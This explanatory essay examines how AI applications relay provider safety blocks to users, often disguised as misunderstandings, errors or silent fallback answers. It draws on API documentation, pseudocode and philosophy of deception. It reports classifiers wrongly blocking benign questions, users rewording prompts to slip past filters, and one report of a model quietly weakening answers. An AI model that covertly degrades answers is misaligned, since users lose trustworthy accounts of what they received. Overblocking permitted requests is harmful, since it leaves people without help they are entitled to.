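# When AI applications present safety blocks as ordinary confusion or error

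## Who controls what a blocked user sees

Many people use AI models through an application made by someone other than the model's maker, such as a shop's support bot or a writing tool in an office program. The model's supplier runs automated safety checks on this traffic and blocks some answers. The user may never learn that an answer was blocked, because the application's software produces the text on the screen.

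Suppose a customer of a web-hosting company asks its support bot how to tell whether a stranger has logged in to her account. The question is harmless and of the kind the bot is meant to answer, but a filter at the model's supplier flags it as possible help with hacking and blocks it. The bot replies, "Sorry, I didn't understand that." She rewords the question and gets the same reply. Before each reply, the bot's software receives a short record of the policy area under which the filter blocked the request. Google's *Generative fallback*, the documentation for a feature of its chatbot builder Dialogflow CX, describes bots that do much the same.

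### Three parties and what each can see

The *model provider* makes and serves the AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers, and Microsoft acts as one when it serves OpenAI's models from its Azure cloud behind its own filters. The *application developer*, here the hosting company, builds a product on the provider's model and controls what its users see. The *end user* types into the product. A *safety block* is any intervention by the provider that stops, cuts short or redirects an answer for safety or policy reasons.

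Every exchange passes through the developer's software twice. The software first takes what the end user typed, usually adds the earlier conversation and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that the end user does not normally see), and sends it all to the provider's API, the interface through which one program calls another. The provider may run a *classifier*, an automated filter separate from the model, on this input, the model's answer, or both. It then returns a structured record containing the text of the answer, if there is one, and some machine-readable fields. The developer's code selects what to display from that record.

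The provider sees the request and its own classifier's verdict, but not the end user's screen. It may not know which end user sent the request, because OpenAI's guide to safety checks recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable identifier for each end user, hashed to keep personal details out. The developer can see the instructions, the user's message and the record the provider returns, while the end user sees what the application displays.

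A blocked user will find it hard to guess why a block happened, since the cause may be text she did not write. For example, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the wording that triggers it can be in the system prompt or a tool description.

### Refusals that the model writes itself

In a *model refusal*, no filter steps in and the model itself declines in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes this as a standard text response, so an application that displays whatever text arrives will display the refusal too. It is the only safety block that reaches the end user by default, and the developer would have to do extra work to hide it. However, the developer cannot easily count such refusals or treat them differently from answers.

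OpenAI handles refusals differently when an application needs the model's output in a fixed data format, such as a calendar entry with a name and a date. A refusal in prose does not fit the format, so OpenAI puts it in a separate field called `refusal`, where code can detect it, according to its guide to structured outputs. The calendar program then finds no name or date, and the user no longer sees the refusal by default. It appears on the screen only if the developer has written code to display it.

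### Classifier blocks before or during the answer

When a classifier declines a request, the end user may get no text from the model. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven Claude models that can return such a block, including Claude Fable 5.2. The response has HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, and its content is empty if the classifier acts before the model has produced anything. The *stop reason*, the field that records why the answer ended, is "refusal".

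Two more fields give the reason for the block. The first is a policy category: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction`, or `general_harms` for everything else. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work can trigger `cyber`. The second is an explanation in plain English, for example that the request "could enable cyber harm". Anthropic advises developers to display this explanation but not to parse it in code, because the wording may change. The hosting company could have shown it to the customer unchanged.

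Both fields can also be null when the refusal does not map to a named category. Anthropic describes the null as a permanent value, so developers should not expect a reason to appear there later. In that case, even a developer who wants to explain the block can tell the user only that the provider declined the request.

Anthropic warns that a developer who watches only for errors will not notice these blocks, because the status is 200. A block can also arrive partway through an answer, when part of it is already on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer and either remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier or clear the conversation, because continuing with the old history brings further refusals. If the hosting company's code leaves the history unchanged, the customer may still be refused after she changes the subject to her invoice.

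Google's *Safety and content filters* covers a version of the Gemini interface that reports blocked questions and blocked answers separately. A rejected prompt produces a `blockReason`, but one of the listed values means only that the reason is unspecified. A stopped answer produces a `finishReason` such as `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` (usually child sexual abuse material) or `SPII` (sensitive personal information). The filter clears the answer's content, and Google's sample code, which prints the reply's text, prints "None" after a block.

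The `SAFETY` code gives the developer much more detail. Google's example shows an answer that the filter blocked as dangerous content, with a probability score of 0.95 and a medium severity rating, alongside scores for three other categories. Developers can also set this filter's thresholds, and Google has left it off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Rejected requests that come back as errors

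Other blocks reach the developer as failed calls. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that trips a filter returns HTTP status 400, the code for a bad request, with the error code `content_filter`. If the filter stops the answer instead, the call usually succeeds, with `content_filter` as the finish reason. Anthropic also uses 400 errors, both for input that fails its validation checks, including a copyright check, and for ordinary programming mistakes. A developer who handles all 400 errors the same way will not distinguish safety blocks from bugs.

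The error an application receives may contain plenty of detail. *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a post on Microsoft's question forum, describes a system that prepares quotations for industrial safety equipment. A routine query for a gas detection tube, used to monitor workplace air, returned a 400 error. The error included the `content_filter` code, an inner code for a violation of Microsoft's AI policy, and a result for each harm category. All the categories were clear except one relating to physical harm, which was rated medium severity. The developer could infer that a chemical term in the product's name had probably triggered the filter. But these details went to the quotation system, and a buyer would have seen only what that system displayed.

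OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error is harder to interpret because it can have two causes. It applies to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the usual cause is an accumulation of suspicious traffic. Once that traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then return the error. If the developer has not supplied identifiers for individual end users, the suspension can cover the developer's whole organisation, so a person with an innocent question may get an error caused by someone else's behaviour.

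For customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from retaining their data, the same code can also mean that a classifier flagged just the current request. The code can arrive partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

OpenAI can also hold back a streamed reply to a user who may be violating its policies while it runs further checks. If the checks fail, the reply never starts. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the delay. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the end user's identifier, and later requests return an `identifier blocked` error. OpenAI's general guide to error codes lists neither this error nor `cyber_policy`. Its entry for bad requests covers only malformed requests and missing parameters, so a developer who relies on that guide alone would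 not learn that safety errors exist.

| Provider | When it blocks the request | When it stops the answer | Grounds available to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HTTP 200, stop reason `refusal`, empty content | Same stop reason, after partial text | Category and displayable explanation; either can be null |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | Error code `cyber_policy` | Same error in the middle of the stream | The error code |
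| Google | `blockReason` in the prompt feedback | `finishReason` such as `SAFETY`; content cleared | The code, with scores for the adjustable filters |
| Microsoft | HTTP 400, error code `content_filter` | Finish reason `content_filter` | Harm category and severity |

### Where the signal stops

Every entry in that table is a message to software, and none of these interfaces shows the end user a notice. The call normally runs between the developer's server and the provider's, so the codes reach the user's device only if the developer forwards them. The providers' technical guides leave it to the developer to decide what the user sees. Microsoft writes that how developers act on a filtered result "will be application specific". OpenAI writes that they "might present the refusal" in the interface or handle it in code. Anthropic recommends user-friendly custom messages, and also recommends retrying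 on another Claude model "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user".

By contrast, a provider that runs the application itself can tell users about a safety check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page that covers both ChatGPT and the API, mentions a notice that people may see during a check and asks anyone reporting a mistaken block to quote the exact safety message. The hosting company's customer has no such message to quote, which affects complaints and the correction of filters.

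Developers do not always use the control they have. Many build on ready-made platforms that come with stock replies, and a small firm may never open the settings page where it could change them. The end user then gets the platform's default wording as the explanation.

### What makes a block disguised

A *disguised block* is a safety block that the application presents to the end user as a misunderstanding, a technical fault, or a normal answer. Whether a block is disguised depends on what the display would lead a reasonable person to believe, not on what the developer intended. A developer who wants to conceal the filter and one who never wrote any code for refusals can show their users the same message.

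A plain refusal doesn't disguise a block, even if it gives no reason. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, the default reply to flagged content begins "I can't help with that", according to Microsoft's *Mission 06*, a training page for developers. The end user doesn't learn which rule applied or whose rule it was, but she does learn that the bot won't help with this request, so she can take the question elsewhere. If the bot instead replies "I didn't understand", she rewords a question that was already clear, and if it replies "Something went wrong, try again later", she waits for a repair that nobody is making.

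Copilot Studio treats a filtered message and an unrecognized question as separate events. The first raises an error named ContentFiltered, while the second triggers a routine that asks the end user to rephrase. Dialogflow CX can give the same response to both. When a question matches none of the topics the developer has prepared, the generative fallback feature uses a language model to write a reply. If the prompt or the reply contains a banned phrase, or fails the safety check for another reason, the bot sends its regular no-match response instead. Google's *Increase intent coverage and handle errors gracefully with generative fallback* (2023), a tutorial about a scuba-booking bot, gives "Sorry I'm not sure how to help" as a typical no-match response.

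That message is partly true, because the bot had failed to match the question to a topic. But the model would have answered if the check had not intervened. Some stock replies are less accurate. In the Google Cloud forum thread *Generative Fallback*, a developer typed a banned phrase into a bot and got "Sorry could you say that again?" Although the developer could inspect the bot's settings, they still had to ask the forum how to change the reply.

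Some cases are borderline. Anthropic's sample code for handling a refusal prints "Claude was unable to process this request". This is accurate, but someone who doesn't know about classifiers would probably take it for a glitch. A loading spinner that never stops contains no statement, but most people would read it as a fault.

Answers from a *fallback model*, which takes over when the first model's safety system declines a request, are harder to judge. Anthropic describes these handovers as visible because the record names the model that answered and marks where it took over. The developer can see that record, but if the application displays only the text, the end user sees a normal answer. The block is then disguised under the definition, although the user has an answer and may have lost very little.

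## Five ways a safety block is turned into something else

The hosting company's customer can see at least five different things after the same block, depending on a few lines of the company's code. Suppose the support bot runs on Claude Fable 5 and she asks, "How can I tell whether someone else has logged in to my account?" The classifier flags this as possible help with hacking and stops the request before the model writes anything. If the response follows the sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation, the bot's software receives roughly this:

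```
status:       200 (success)
model:        claude-fable-5
content:      (empty)
stop_reason:  refusal
category:     cyber
explanation:  (one sentence giving possible cyber harm as the reason)
```

In each of the five versions that follow, the company's code leaves that explanation out.

### "I didn't understand"

Many support bots originally matched each question against a list of prepared topics and gave a stock reply when nothing fit. A developer who later adds a language model may keep the stock reply for anything the model doesn't answer.

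```
if the question matches a prepared topic:
    show the prepared reply
else:
    response = ask the model
    if response.stop_reason is "end_turn":
        show response.text
    else:
        show "Sorry, I didn't understand that."
```

The stop reason `end_turn` means the model finished its answer normally. Every other outcome, including a refusal or an answer that ran too long, leads to the last line. The developer probably wrote that line for unclear questions, but the customer's question was clear. The code has dropped both the category and the explanation, and she has no reason to suspect a filter. Rewording might get her past the classifier if she happened to change the part that triggered it.

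In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, this can happen without any mistake by the developer. Its generative answers feature replies to questions using a company's own documents. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting guide, when moderation blocks one of these answers, the feature gives no response and doesn't indicate that moderation was the cause. The user sees something like "I'm not sure how to help with that. Can you try rephrasing?", although the exact text depends on the bot.

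The guide lists several other causes for the same reply: the search found no documents, the user lacks permission to read them, the login is set up incorrectly, or a file is too large. An employee can't tell whether an answer was filtered or a document is missing. To find out, the developer has to connect the bot to a logging service, Azure Application Insights, and search its records for filtered answers. Microsoft advises developers who think the filter made a mistake to contact customer support, but a developer who never set up the logging may not know there is anything to report.

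According to Microsoft, a traditional chatbot asks the user twice to rephrase and then transfers them to a human agent. With such a bot, the hosting customer would reword her question twice for nothing before reaching someone who could help. The agent wouldn't know about the filter either, unless the developer had passed that information along.

Google's Dialogflow CX also sends its stock no-match reply when a safety check blocks a generated reply. The check covers the whole prompt, and developers can include the earlier conversation in that prompt. A phrase from three messages ago could therefore trigger the check on a harmless question, and the bot would ask the user to repeat the question.

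The developer on Google's forum who ran into this had turned on generated replies for every unmatched question, and was puzzled that a banned phrase bypassed them. The answers on the forum didn't explain why. Developers can edit the list of banned phrases, so this isn't strictly a provider's safety block. But Dialogflow does the same thing when its other safety checks reject a reply.

### "Something went wrong"

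In the second version, the developer expects every successful call to return some text.

```
try:
    response = ask the model
    show the first item in response.content
if anything fails:
    show "Something went wrong. Please try again later."
```

The call succeeds but returns an empty content list. When the code tries to read the first item, the program raises an error, and the error handler shows the apology. The safety block has triggered a real fault in the hosting company's own code. The company's error log records an attempt to read a missing item. An engineer who sees the log will look for a bug and may fix it by checking for empty content, which prevents the crash but doesn't identify the block.

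Empty content is not a reliable sign of a refusal. Anthropic also documents empty responses with the stop reason `end_turn`, where the model finished normally and had nothing to add. It advises checking the stop reason itself.

The hosting company won't see this block on its bill either, because Anthropic doesn't charge for a `cyber` refusal that arrives before any output. It does charge for refusals in three other categories, where it measures few false positives. The customer tries again an hour later and gets the same apology.

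Marin (2026), a developer writing on Microsoft's question forum, reported a partly disguised block. Marin had used Copilot Studio to build an assistant for internal documentation in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Once deployed, it kept showing "An error has occurred. Error code: ContentFiltered", followed by a conversation number and a time. Someone who knows about content filters would understand the code. Most employees would probably read the first sentence and assume the assistant had broken down, but they could give the code to the help desk.

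### "I can only help with hosting questions"

The third version checks for a refusal correctly. The false information is in the message.

```
response = ask the model
if response.stop_reason is "refusal":
    show "I can only help with questions about your hosting account."
else:
    show response.text
```

Unlike a request to rephrase, this at least tells the customer that the bot won't answer. But her question was about her hosting account, and she may conclude that the company doesn't deal with break-ins, even though its support staff handle them every day.

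Microsoft teaches a version of this wording in *Mission 06*, its training page on Copilot Studio, using the example of a bot that helps recruiters prepare job interviews. The page suggests replacing the default "I can't help with that" with "I need to keep our conversation focused on appropriate business topics." That is a fair reply to one of the page's test questions, which asks the bot to list its usernames and passwords. But after a false positive, the same reply would wrongly imply that a recruiter's question was inappropriate.

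The exercise then has developers add a similar sentence, about legally compliant hiring practices, to the error handler, in the branch for all errors outside test mode. As written, a real outage would also display this sentence, and a recruiter would read a warning about her conduct because a server was down.

Moveworks makes an assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as company policy. According to its documentation, when the toxicity filter flags a request, the assistant deliberately doesn't mention the problem and gives a message like "I'm unable to assist with that request". This is close to a plain refusal. Most people would understand that the assistant isn't going to help, although "unable" hints at a missing ability.

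Moveworks also acknowledges that the filter can be too broad for HR questions. It gives "how do I report harassment?" as an example of a request that administrators may need to unblock. An employee who asks that and is told only that the assistant can't help might think her employer has no procedure for reporting harassment.

Administrators can correct this by listing up to ten topics, each marked as allowed or blocked. These exceptions apply only to the filter that belongs to Moveworks, the application developer. OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure service runs a separate check that Moveworks can't control, so the harassment question could pass the first filter and still fail the second.

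### Another model answers

In the fourth version the customer gets what she wanted.

```
response = ask the model, with fallbacks = "default"
show response.text
```

She reads a normal explanation of how to check her login history, with no sign that a filter stopped her question and that a different model wrote the reply.

The `fallbacks` setting turns on server-side fallback, a beta feature of Anthropic's API. The developer must include it in every request, and can either name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose. Fable 5's classifier declines the question as before, under the category `cyber`. Anthropic's server then sends the same request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so suppose that model answers here. Some categories have no recommended substitute, so a request that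 tries to extract the model's reasoning, for example, is still refused.

All this happens within one call, so the hosting company receives a single response with status 200 and the stop reason `end_turn`, like any other answer. The response does contain evidence of the switch. Its `model` field holds the name of the model that answered, a marker before the text identifies both models and the refusal category, and a usage record lists each attempt. But the code above displays only the text.

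A developer who wants to tell users about the switch might write code that looks for the marker. The code would detect the first switch but could miss the responses that follow. For about an hour, Anthropic's server keeps a record of which model took over a conversation, and it can send later messages straight to that model. No classifier declines those messages, so their responses contain no marker.

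| Part of the response | When the first model declines and the second answers | When a later message goes straight to the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | `end_turn` | `end_turn` |
| `model` field | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Handoff marker | Present, before the text | Absent |
| Usage record | An entry for each model | A fallback entry for Opus only |

If the customer next asks about her invoice, Opus 4.8 may answer that too. Because only the first reply would show a notice, she would reasonably assume that the original model was back. To avoid this, the developer has to check the usage record on every message.

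With streaming, text appears on the screen as the model writes it. If the classifier intervenes partway through an answer, Opus 4.8 continues from the existing text, and the customer reads one reply written by two models. The start of the stream still names Fable 5, so software that notes the model at that point will record the wrong one. Without streaming, the API leaves out the unfinished part and Opus 4.8 starts afresh.

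Developers had less information about the retry when Anthropic introduced the feature. In Anthropic's June 2026 guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace described the retry as "invisible" when a block came before any streamed text, because the stream contained no event for it. Developers had to check the usage record at the end. According to the current documentation, such a stream now begins with the marker.

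The retry doesn't always work. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, or the hosting company has used up its allowance for that model, the API returns the refusal with a suggested model to try directly. The customer then sees whatever the bot displays for an empty response. The same question could get her a useful answer in the morning and "Something went wrong" in the afternoon.

Anthropic advises developers to retry "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user" so that people get an answer, which is plainly better than an error message when the question is harmless. The advice includes no instruction to conceal the switch or to mention it.

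Anthropic does tell users about the switch in its own apps. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users see a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they decide whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, has given conflicting accounts of what its users see. Its documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* says that Cursor sends a flagged request to Claude Opus "so your work continues without an error", and doesn't mention a notice. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back to...*, a user suspected that some of their work had gone to Opus. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that the editor had no indicator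 for this. The request still appeared as Fable 5, and only the usage or billing breakdown showed the other model.

However, a reply in the announcement thread, Cursor's *Claude Fable 5*, quotes a message users will see that begins "Fable 5 hit a safety filter". It isn't clear which reply came first. Cursor may have added the notice later, or it may appear only in some situations. Earlier in the thread, one user had objected, "I don't want to be routed to Opus without knowing." This user would rather have stopped the chat and chosen Opus.

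A programmer has more reason to care about this than the hosting customer. The programmer picked a particular model, pays more for it and may be judging its work. The customer probably doesn't know which model the bot uses and wanted only a correct answer.

A blocked request can also fall back to another company's model. LiteLLM, a library that connects an application to many providers, converts their different policy errors into one common type, and a developer can name a substitute model for those errors. An example in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* passes a request from Azure OpenAI to Anthropic after a content policy violation. OpenRouter is a service that forwards requests to many models. According to its *Model Fallbacks*, any error can trigger a switch to the developer's backup model by default, whether it is a moderation flag or an ordinary outage.

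Both let the developer see that a fallback happened. LiteLLM's spending log records the model group the application first requested and the number of fallback attempts, while OpenRouter's response names the model used. An end user who sees only the text won't know that a second company received the question after the first refused it.

The developer can discover the switch in each of these cases. But Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first also weakened some answers about AI development without telling the user.

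### The refusal counts as an answer

The last version has no special handling at all.

```
response = ask the model
save the question and response.text, with status = "answered"
show response.text
```

The call succeeded, so the software marks the question as answered. The customer sees an empty reply and will probably think it's a glitch. If the classifier had stopped the reply partway through, this code would display and save the fragment as a complete answer.

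A refusal written in polite prose is harder to spot in the records. *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production*, Anhaia's guide for programmers, opens with a support ticket about software that logged a refusal as a normal answer and showed it to the user. The ticket seems to be an illustration rather than a particular incident, but Anhaia adds that most of the code they have seen treats five different stop reasons as one. The user can tell from a polite refusal that the bot has declined, but the hosting company's log records it as an answer. If the company tracks the share of questions its bot answers, every such refusal raises the figure.

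The same thing can happen when a company sends requests in bulk. Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded" because the API processed it without an error, so a developer who counts successes will also count refusals.

Researchers who test models face the same problem. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, treats a refusal as ordinary output by default and scores it. The score is typically zero, which the Inspect guide *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

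Suppose a test has 100 security tasks. The classifier blocks 20, and Fable 5 solves 60 of the other 80. Its reported score is 60 percent, although it solved 75 percent of the tasks it was allowed to attempt. If the tester turns on a fallback model that solves 10 of the blocked tasks, the total rises to 70 percent, but those 10 tasks shouldn't be credited to Fable 5.

Inspect has tools to prevent both mistakes. One option, which the tester has to switch on, turns each refusal into an explicit error. Inspect also counts the answers from a fallback model and labels them in its viewer.

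Evaluators of Fable 5 needed this kind of record. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some evaluators ran their tests through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. Bricken and colleagues also warned developers that usage statistics based on the model they requested will be wrong whenever another model responds instead.

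### Careless defaults and deliberate choices

The code often shows whether someone meant to hide a block. If one branch handles refusals together with unclear questions and server failures, the developer may never have thought about refusals. If the code checks for a refusal and then displays a false reason, someone chose that reason.

By this test, the stock replies in Dialogflow and Copilot Studio's generative answers are defaults, which a developer gets by doing nothing. Marin's error message looks like another default, since Copilot Studio lets developers write a clearer one. Moveworks made a choice and documented it. Whoever wrote the sample messages in Microsoft's training exercise also made a choice, but presented the messages as a friendlier alternative to generic errors, not as a way to hide anything.

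Cursor deliberately sent flagged requests to Opus, but the missing indicator looks more like an unfinished feature, because the person who confirmed it was missing also filed a request to add it. Cursor has also failed to notify users of a model change when no safety filter was involved. *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*, a bug report on its forum, describes a user choosing Fable 5 while that model was unavailable. Cursor used its Composer model instead, but the menu still showed Fable and no message explained the change. So a missing notice is weak evidence that a company wants to hide its safety filters.

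A bot may answer blocked questions with "I didn't understand" by default. If its developer finds out and leaves it that way, the developer has chosen that reply, though the user sees no difference.

Some developers ask what to tell users. In *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer's document-writing application sometimes stopped abruptly when the filter intervened. The developer asked whether to try again or tell users that the cause was safety. Someone replied that this was "up to you", adding that the question "isn't really discussed enough". They suggested either erasing the text and saying that the application can't answer, as Google's Gemini app does, or stopping and saying that it can't continue. They also suggested starting again with a different prompt or another model. The first two options would give the user a plain refusal, while the last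 could produce a normal-looking answer without telling the user about the block.

A developer can also warn people before any block occurs. When GitHub added Claude Opus 5 to Copilot, its programming assistant, it announced that the model's safeguards might block some requests related to security (GitHub, 2026). A programmer who had read the announcement would have some idea why a question about passwords failed.

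### How common disguised blocks are

The guides from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft give no figure for how often applications disguise a block, and the number would be hard to obtain. Only the developer has both the record of a block and the message shown to the user, and a developer whose code mixes refusals with other failures may not have kept a record of which were refusals.

Even the number of mistaken blocks is uncertain. Soon after Fable 5's release, the technology site Tech Jack Solutions noted that developers were reporting false positives on ordinary questions about servers and system settings, but that nobody had quantified them. A count would set an upper limit on how many mistaken blocks applications disguise, but it wouldn't show how many of those mistaken blocks users had recognised.

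The documentation does establish that disguised blocks can occur under standard settings. A developer who builds a bot with Dialogflow's generated replies or Copilot Studio's generative answers can produce them without writing any code. Anhaia's remark about most programmers' code suggests that home-made applications often have the same weakness, but it is one person's impression. The forum posts come from developers and technically skilled users who noticed a problem. A shopper who believes that a bot misunderstood her has no reason to post, so the known cases probably leave out many of the blocks that users mistook for ordinary errors.

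An outside researcher could send the same borderline questions to many applications and record the replies. But "I didn't understand" might be true for some applications, and the researcher couldn't check without seeing the provider's response. Sending the questions directly to the provider would help only a little, because the application adds its own instructions and the filter checks those too.

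Developers are in a better position to detect disguised blocks. Anthropic advises them to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. That gap is roughly the number of refusals that no fallback model answered. If the hosting company also saved the message its bot displayed each time, it could count its own disguised blocks.

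## The case for telling users that a safety rule stopped the answer

The simplest objection to the hosting company's "I didn't understand" is that it was false. A bare "I can't help with that" would meet this objection, but it wouldn't tell the customer that a safety rule had blocked the answer. Knowing this helps the customer decide what to do next.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying and its rivals. Traditionally, a liar tells another person something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The philosophers Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul don't require an intention to deceive. For Carson, a liar makes a false statement that he doesn't believe, in a setting where he *warrants* its truth, or implicitly guarantees it. Saul requires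 only that speakers say something they believe to be false while taking themselves to be in a warranting context.

A developer might display a false error message just to end the exchange, without caring whether anyone believes it. He isn't lying under the traditional definition, but he is under Carson's if an error message carries an implicit guarantee.

People can also mislead with true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before.

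Withholding information leaves a person ignorant without giving her a false belief. Silence isn't a lie on the traditional definition, and philosophers disagree about whether it can be deception. Suppose someone hides a page of the newspaper so that a friend won't learn about a distant earthquake. Some philosophers call this deception, while others say it isn't, because the friend hasn't come to believe anything false.

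The arguments so far concern people who act knowingly, but many disguised blocks come from code that nobody thought about. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, describes two faults that don't require an intention to deceive. A *negligent falsehood* is a false claim that someone makes without taking enough care to check it. In her example, a public health official remembers hearing somewhere that COVID-19 rates are falling and repeats it at a press conference. A bartender who tells a friend the same thing may not be negligent. *Negligent misleading* is making a claim that is likely to mislead, without taking enough care to prevent that.

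### Four messages after the same block

"I didn't understand" is false when a classifier has stopped a clear question. If the developer knows that the sentence appears after blocks, and keeps it so that customers won't suspect a filter, he is lying under all three definitions. This is true even if he wrote the sentence months before the customer read it, because he knew it would be false whenever a block triggered it. If he wrote it for unclear questions and never thought about refusals, it is a negligent falsehood. The Dialogflow version is closer to misleading, since the bot had in fact failed to match the question to a prepared topic.

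"Something went wrong" is so vague that it is hard to call false. It was true of the version of the hosting bot that crashed on an empty response. But the customer will think of a technical fault, so a developer who chose the sentence for that effect has done what Mary did. A developer who never considered the effect has misled the customer negligently. The sentence that often follows, "Please try again later", is a request and states nothing, so it can't be a lie on the traditional definition. People can still deceive with requests, and this one may harm the customer more than the first sentence because it gives her a reason to wait.

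"I can't help with that" is true but leaves out the reason. The customer can't tell whether the bot lacks the ability, the company forbids the topic or a filter blocked the answer. The message can still mislead in some settings, as with the Moveworks assistant and the question about reporting harassment.

When a safety filter blocks an answer, the message "A safety filter stopped this answer" is true and gives the cause. If the developer puts the message in a code branch that also handles outages, it will be false whenever an outage triggers it. It may also make an innocent user think she asked something dangerous.

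Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that deliberate misleading is no better than lying when all else is equal. On this view, a developer who replaces "I didn't understand" with the vaguer "Something went wrong" to escape blame gains nothing morally. In Barber's reconstruction of her reasoning, in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2019), the distinction could matter only because of the outcome, the motive or the method, but the outcome and the motive are the same in both cases, and the difference in method is trivial.

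Sam Berstler disagrees, arguing that misleading has a moral advantage over lying because liars treat other members of their linguistic community unfairly and misleaders don't. Viebahn replies that some lies don't involve this unfairness, and that fairness isn't the only morally relevant difference between lying and misleading.

Barber agrees with Saul about lying and insinuation, but thinks that method can matter. Taking a neighbour's bicycle in the night is worse than asking for it, even if the bicycle ends up in the same place. He proposes a category of *dishonesty*, which covers expressing what one knows to be untrue, whether outright or by hinting. Apart from any false belief it causes, dishonesty is wrong because it abuses the practice of communicating in words.

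On this view, both false explanations are dishonest if the developer intends customers to read them as reports of confusion or a fault. A developer who silently switches to a fallback model and shows only its answer is withholding information about which model wrote it. But if the menu still names the original model, and the developer knows this is wrong, the developer is making a false statement through the application.

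### Who is speaking, and whether anyone believes it

The person who writes an error message can lie through it, although the error handler can't lie because it has no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can lie to one another through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a cash machine. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) discusses a sign that greets each car with "You are our (nth) drive-thru customer". The sign isn't the author of its message, because its designer can predict exactly what it will display for any input. The same is true of a stock reply, because someone wrote the sentence and someone's code determines when it appears.

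Nickel also imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. He calls this speech insincere by design, because the engineers know that drivers expect the fastest route and deliberately give them another. A mechanical fault that gave the same wrong directions wouldn't be insincere. The two versions of the hosting bot differ in much the same way, because one detects a refusal and displays a false reason, while the other crashes on an empty list.

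Text that a model generates is a harder case because nobody wrote the sentence. Nickel suggests treating it as *proxy speech*, for which the person or company that deploys the machine takes responsibility. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also discuss AI systems that generate proxy assertions for human agents. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that naming the owner leaves something out, because commitments made in speech hold between the particular people in a conversation. This objection is serious for chatbots that converse freely, but it has little bearing on a line of text that a programmer typed.

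At least one court has held a deployer responsible for claims its chatbot made. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case about a medical practice whose chatbot allegedly told consumers that the practice's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible as managing directors and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal, so the point isn't settled in Germany.

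Blame is harder to assign on ready-made platforms, because Google or Microsoft writes the stock reply and the firm that displays it may never have read it. Saul thinks that a journalist or doctor who repeats a falsehood is negligent, because they should know to check, while an ordinary person may not be. By that reasoning, a hobbyist who leaves the default reply in place is less at fault than the platform's maker, who knows which events trigger it. A company that runs customer support for thousands of people is more like the journalist.

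The hosting customer clearly takes the message literally, since she rewords her question. A developer therefore can't defend it by saying that nobody takes these messages literally. That defence works only when the listener knows the intended meaning. In the encyclopedia's standard example of a polite untruth, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home". On the traditional definition, the servant hasn't lied if both of them understand this to mean that Madam doesn't want to see the visitor.

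She also has good reason to believe the bot, because computers often misunderstand people. In 2020, *Responses to addiction help-seeking from Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, and Bixby* reported on 70 requests such as "help me quit drugs". Only four got a single definite response, and the rest produced confusion, for example "did I say something wrong?" Language models are much better at understanding requests, but many users learned from older assistants what such a message means.

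If users came to read "I didn't understand" as a sign that a safety rule had blocked the answer, the phrase would no longer deceive them. But it would also lose its proper use, because someone whose question really was unclear couldn't tell whether to reword it.

### What users can do once they know

The hosting customer most urgently needs to find help elsewhere, because a stranger may be in her account while she writes a third version of her question. A plain refusal would be enough to send her to the company's support staff, who could deal with the problem at once.

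She would also stop rewording her message, or at least reword it with some idea of the problem. Rewording sometimes works, but it can't remove a trigger that lies outside her message, and asking her to rephrase may make things worse. OpenAI can suspend access when suspicious traffic accumulates, so if a bot asks a blocked user to try again, she could send several more requests that a filter counts against her or the developer.

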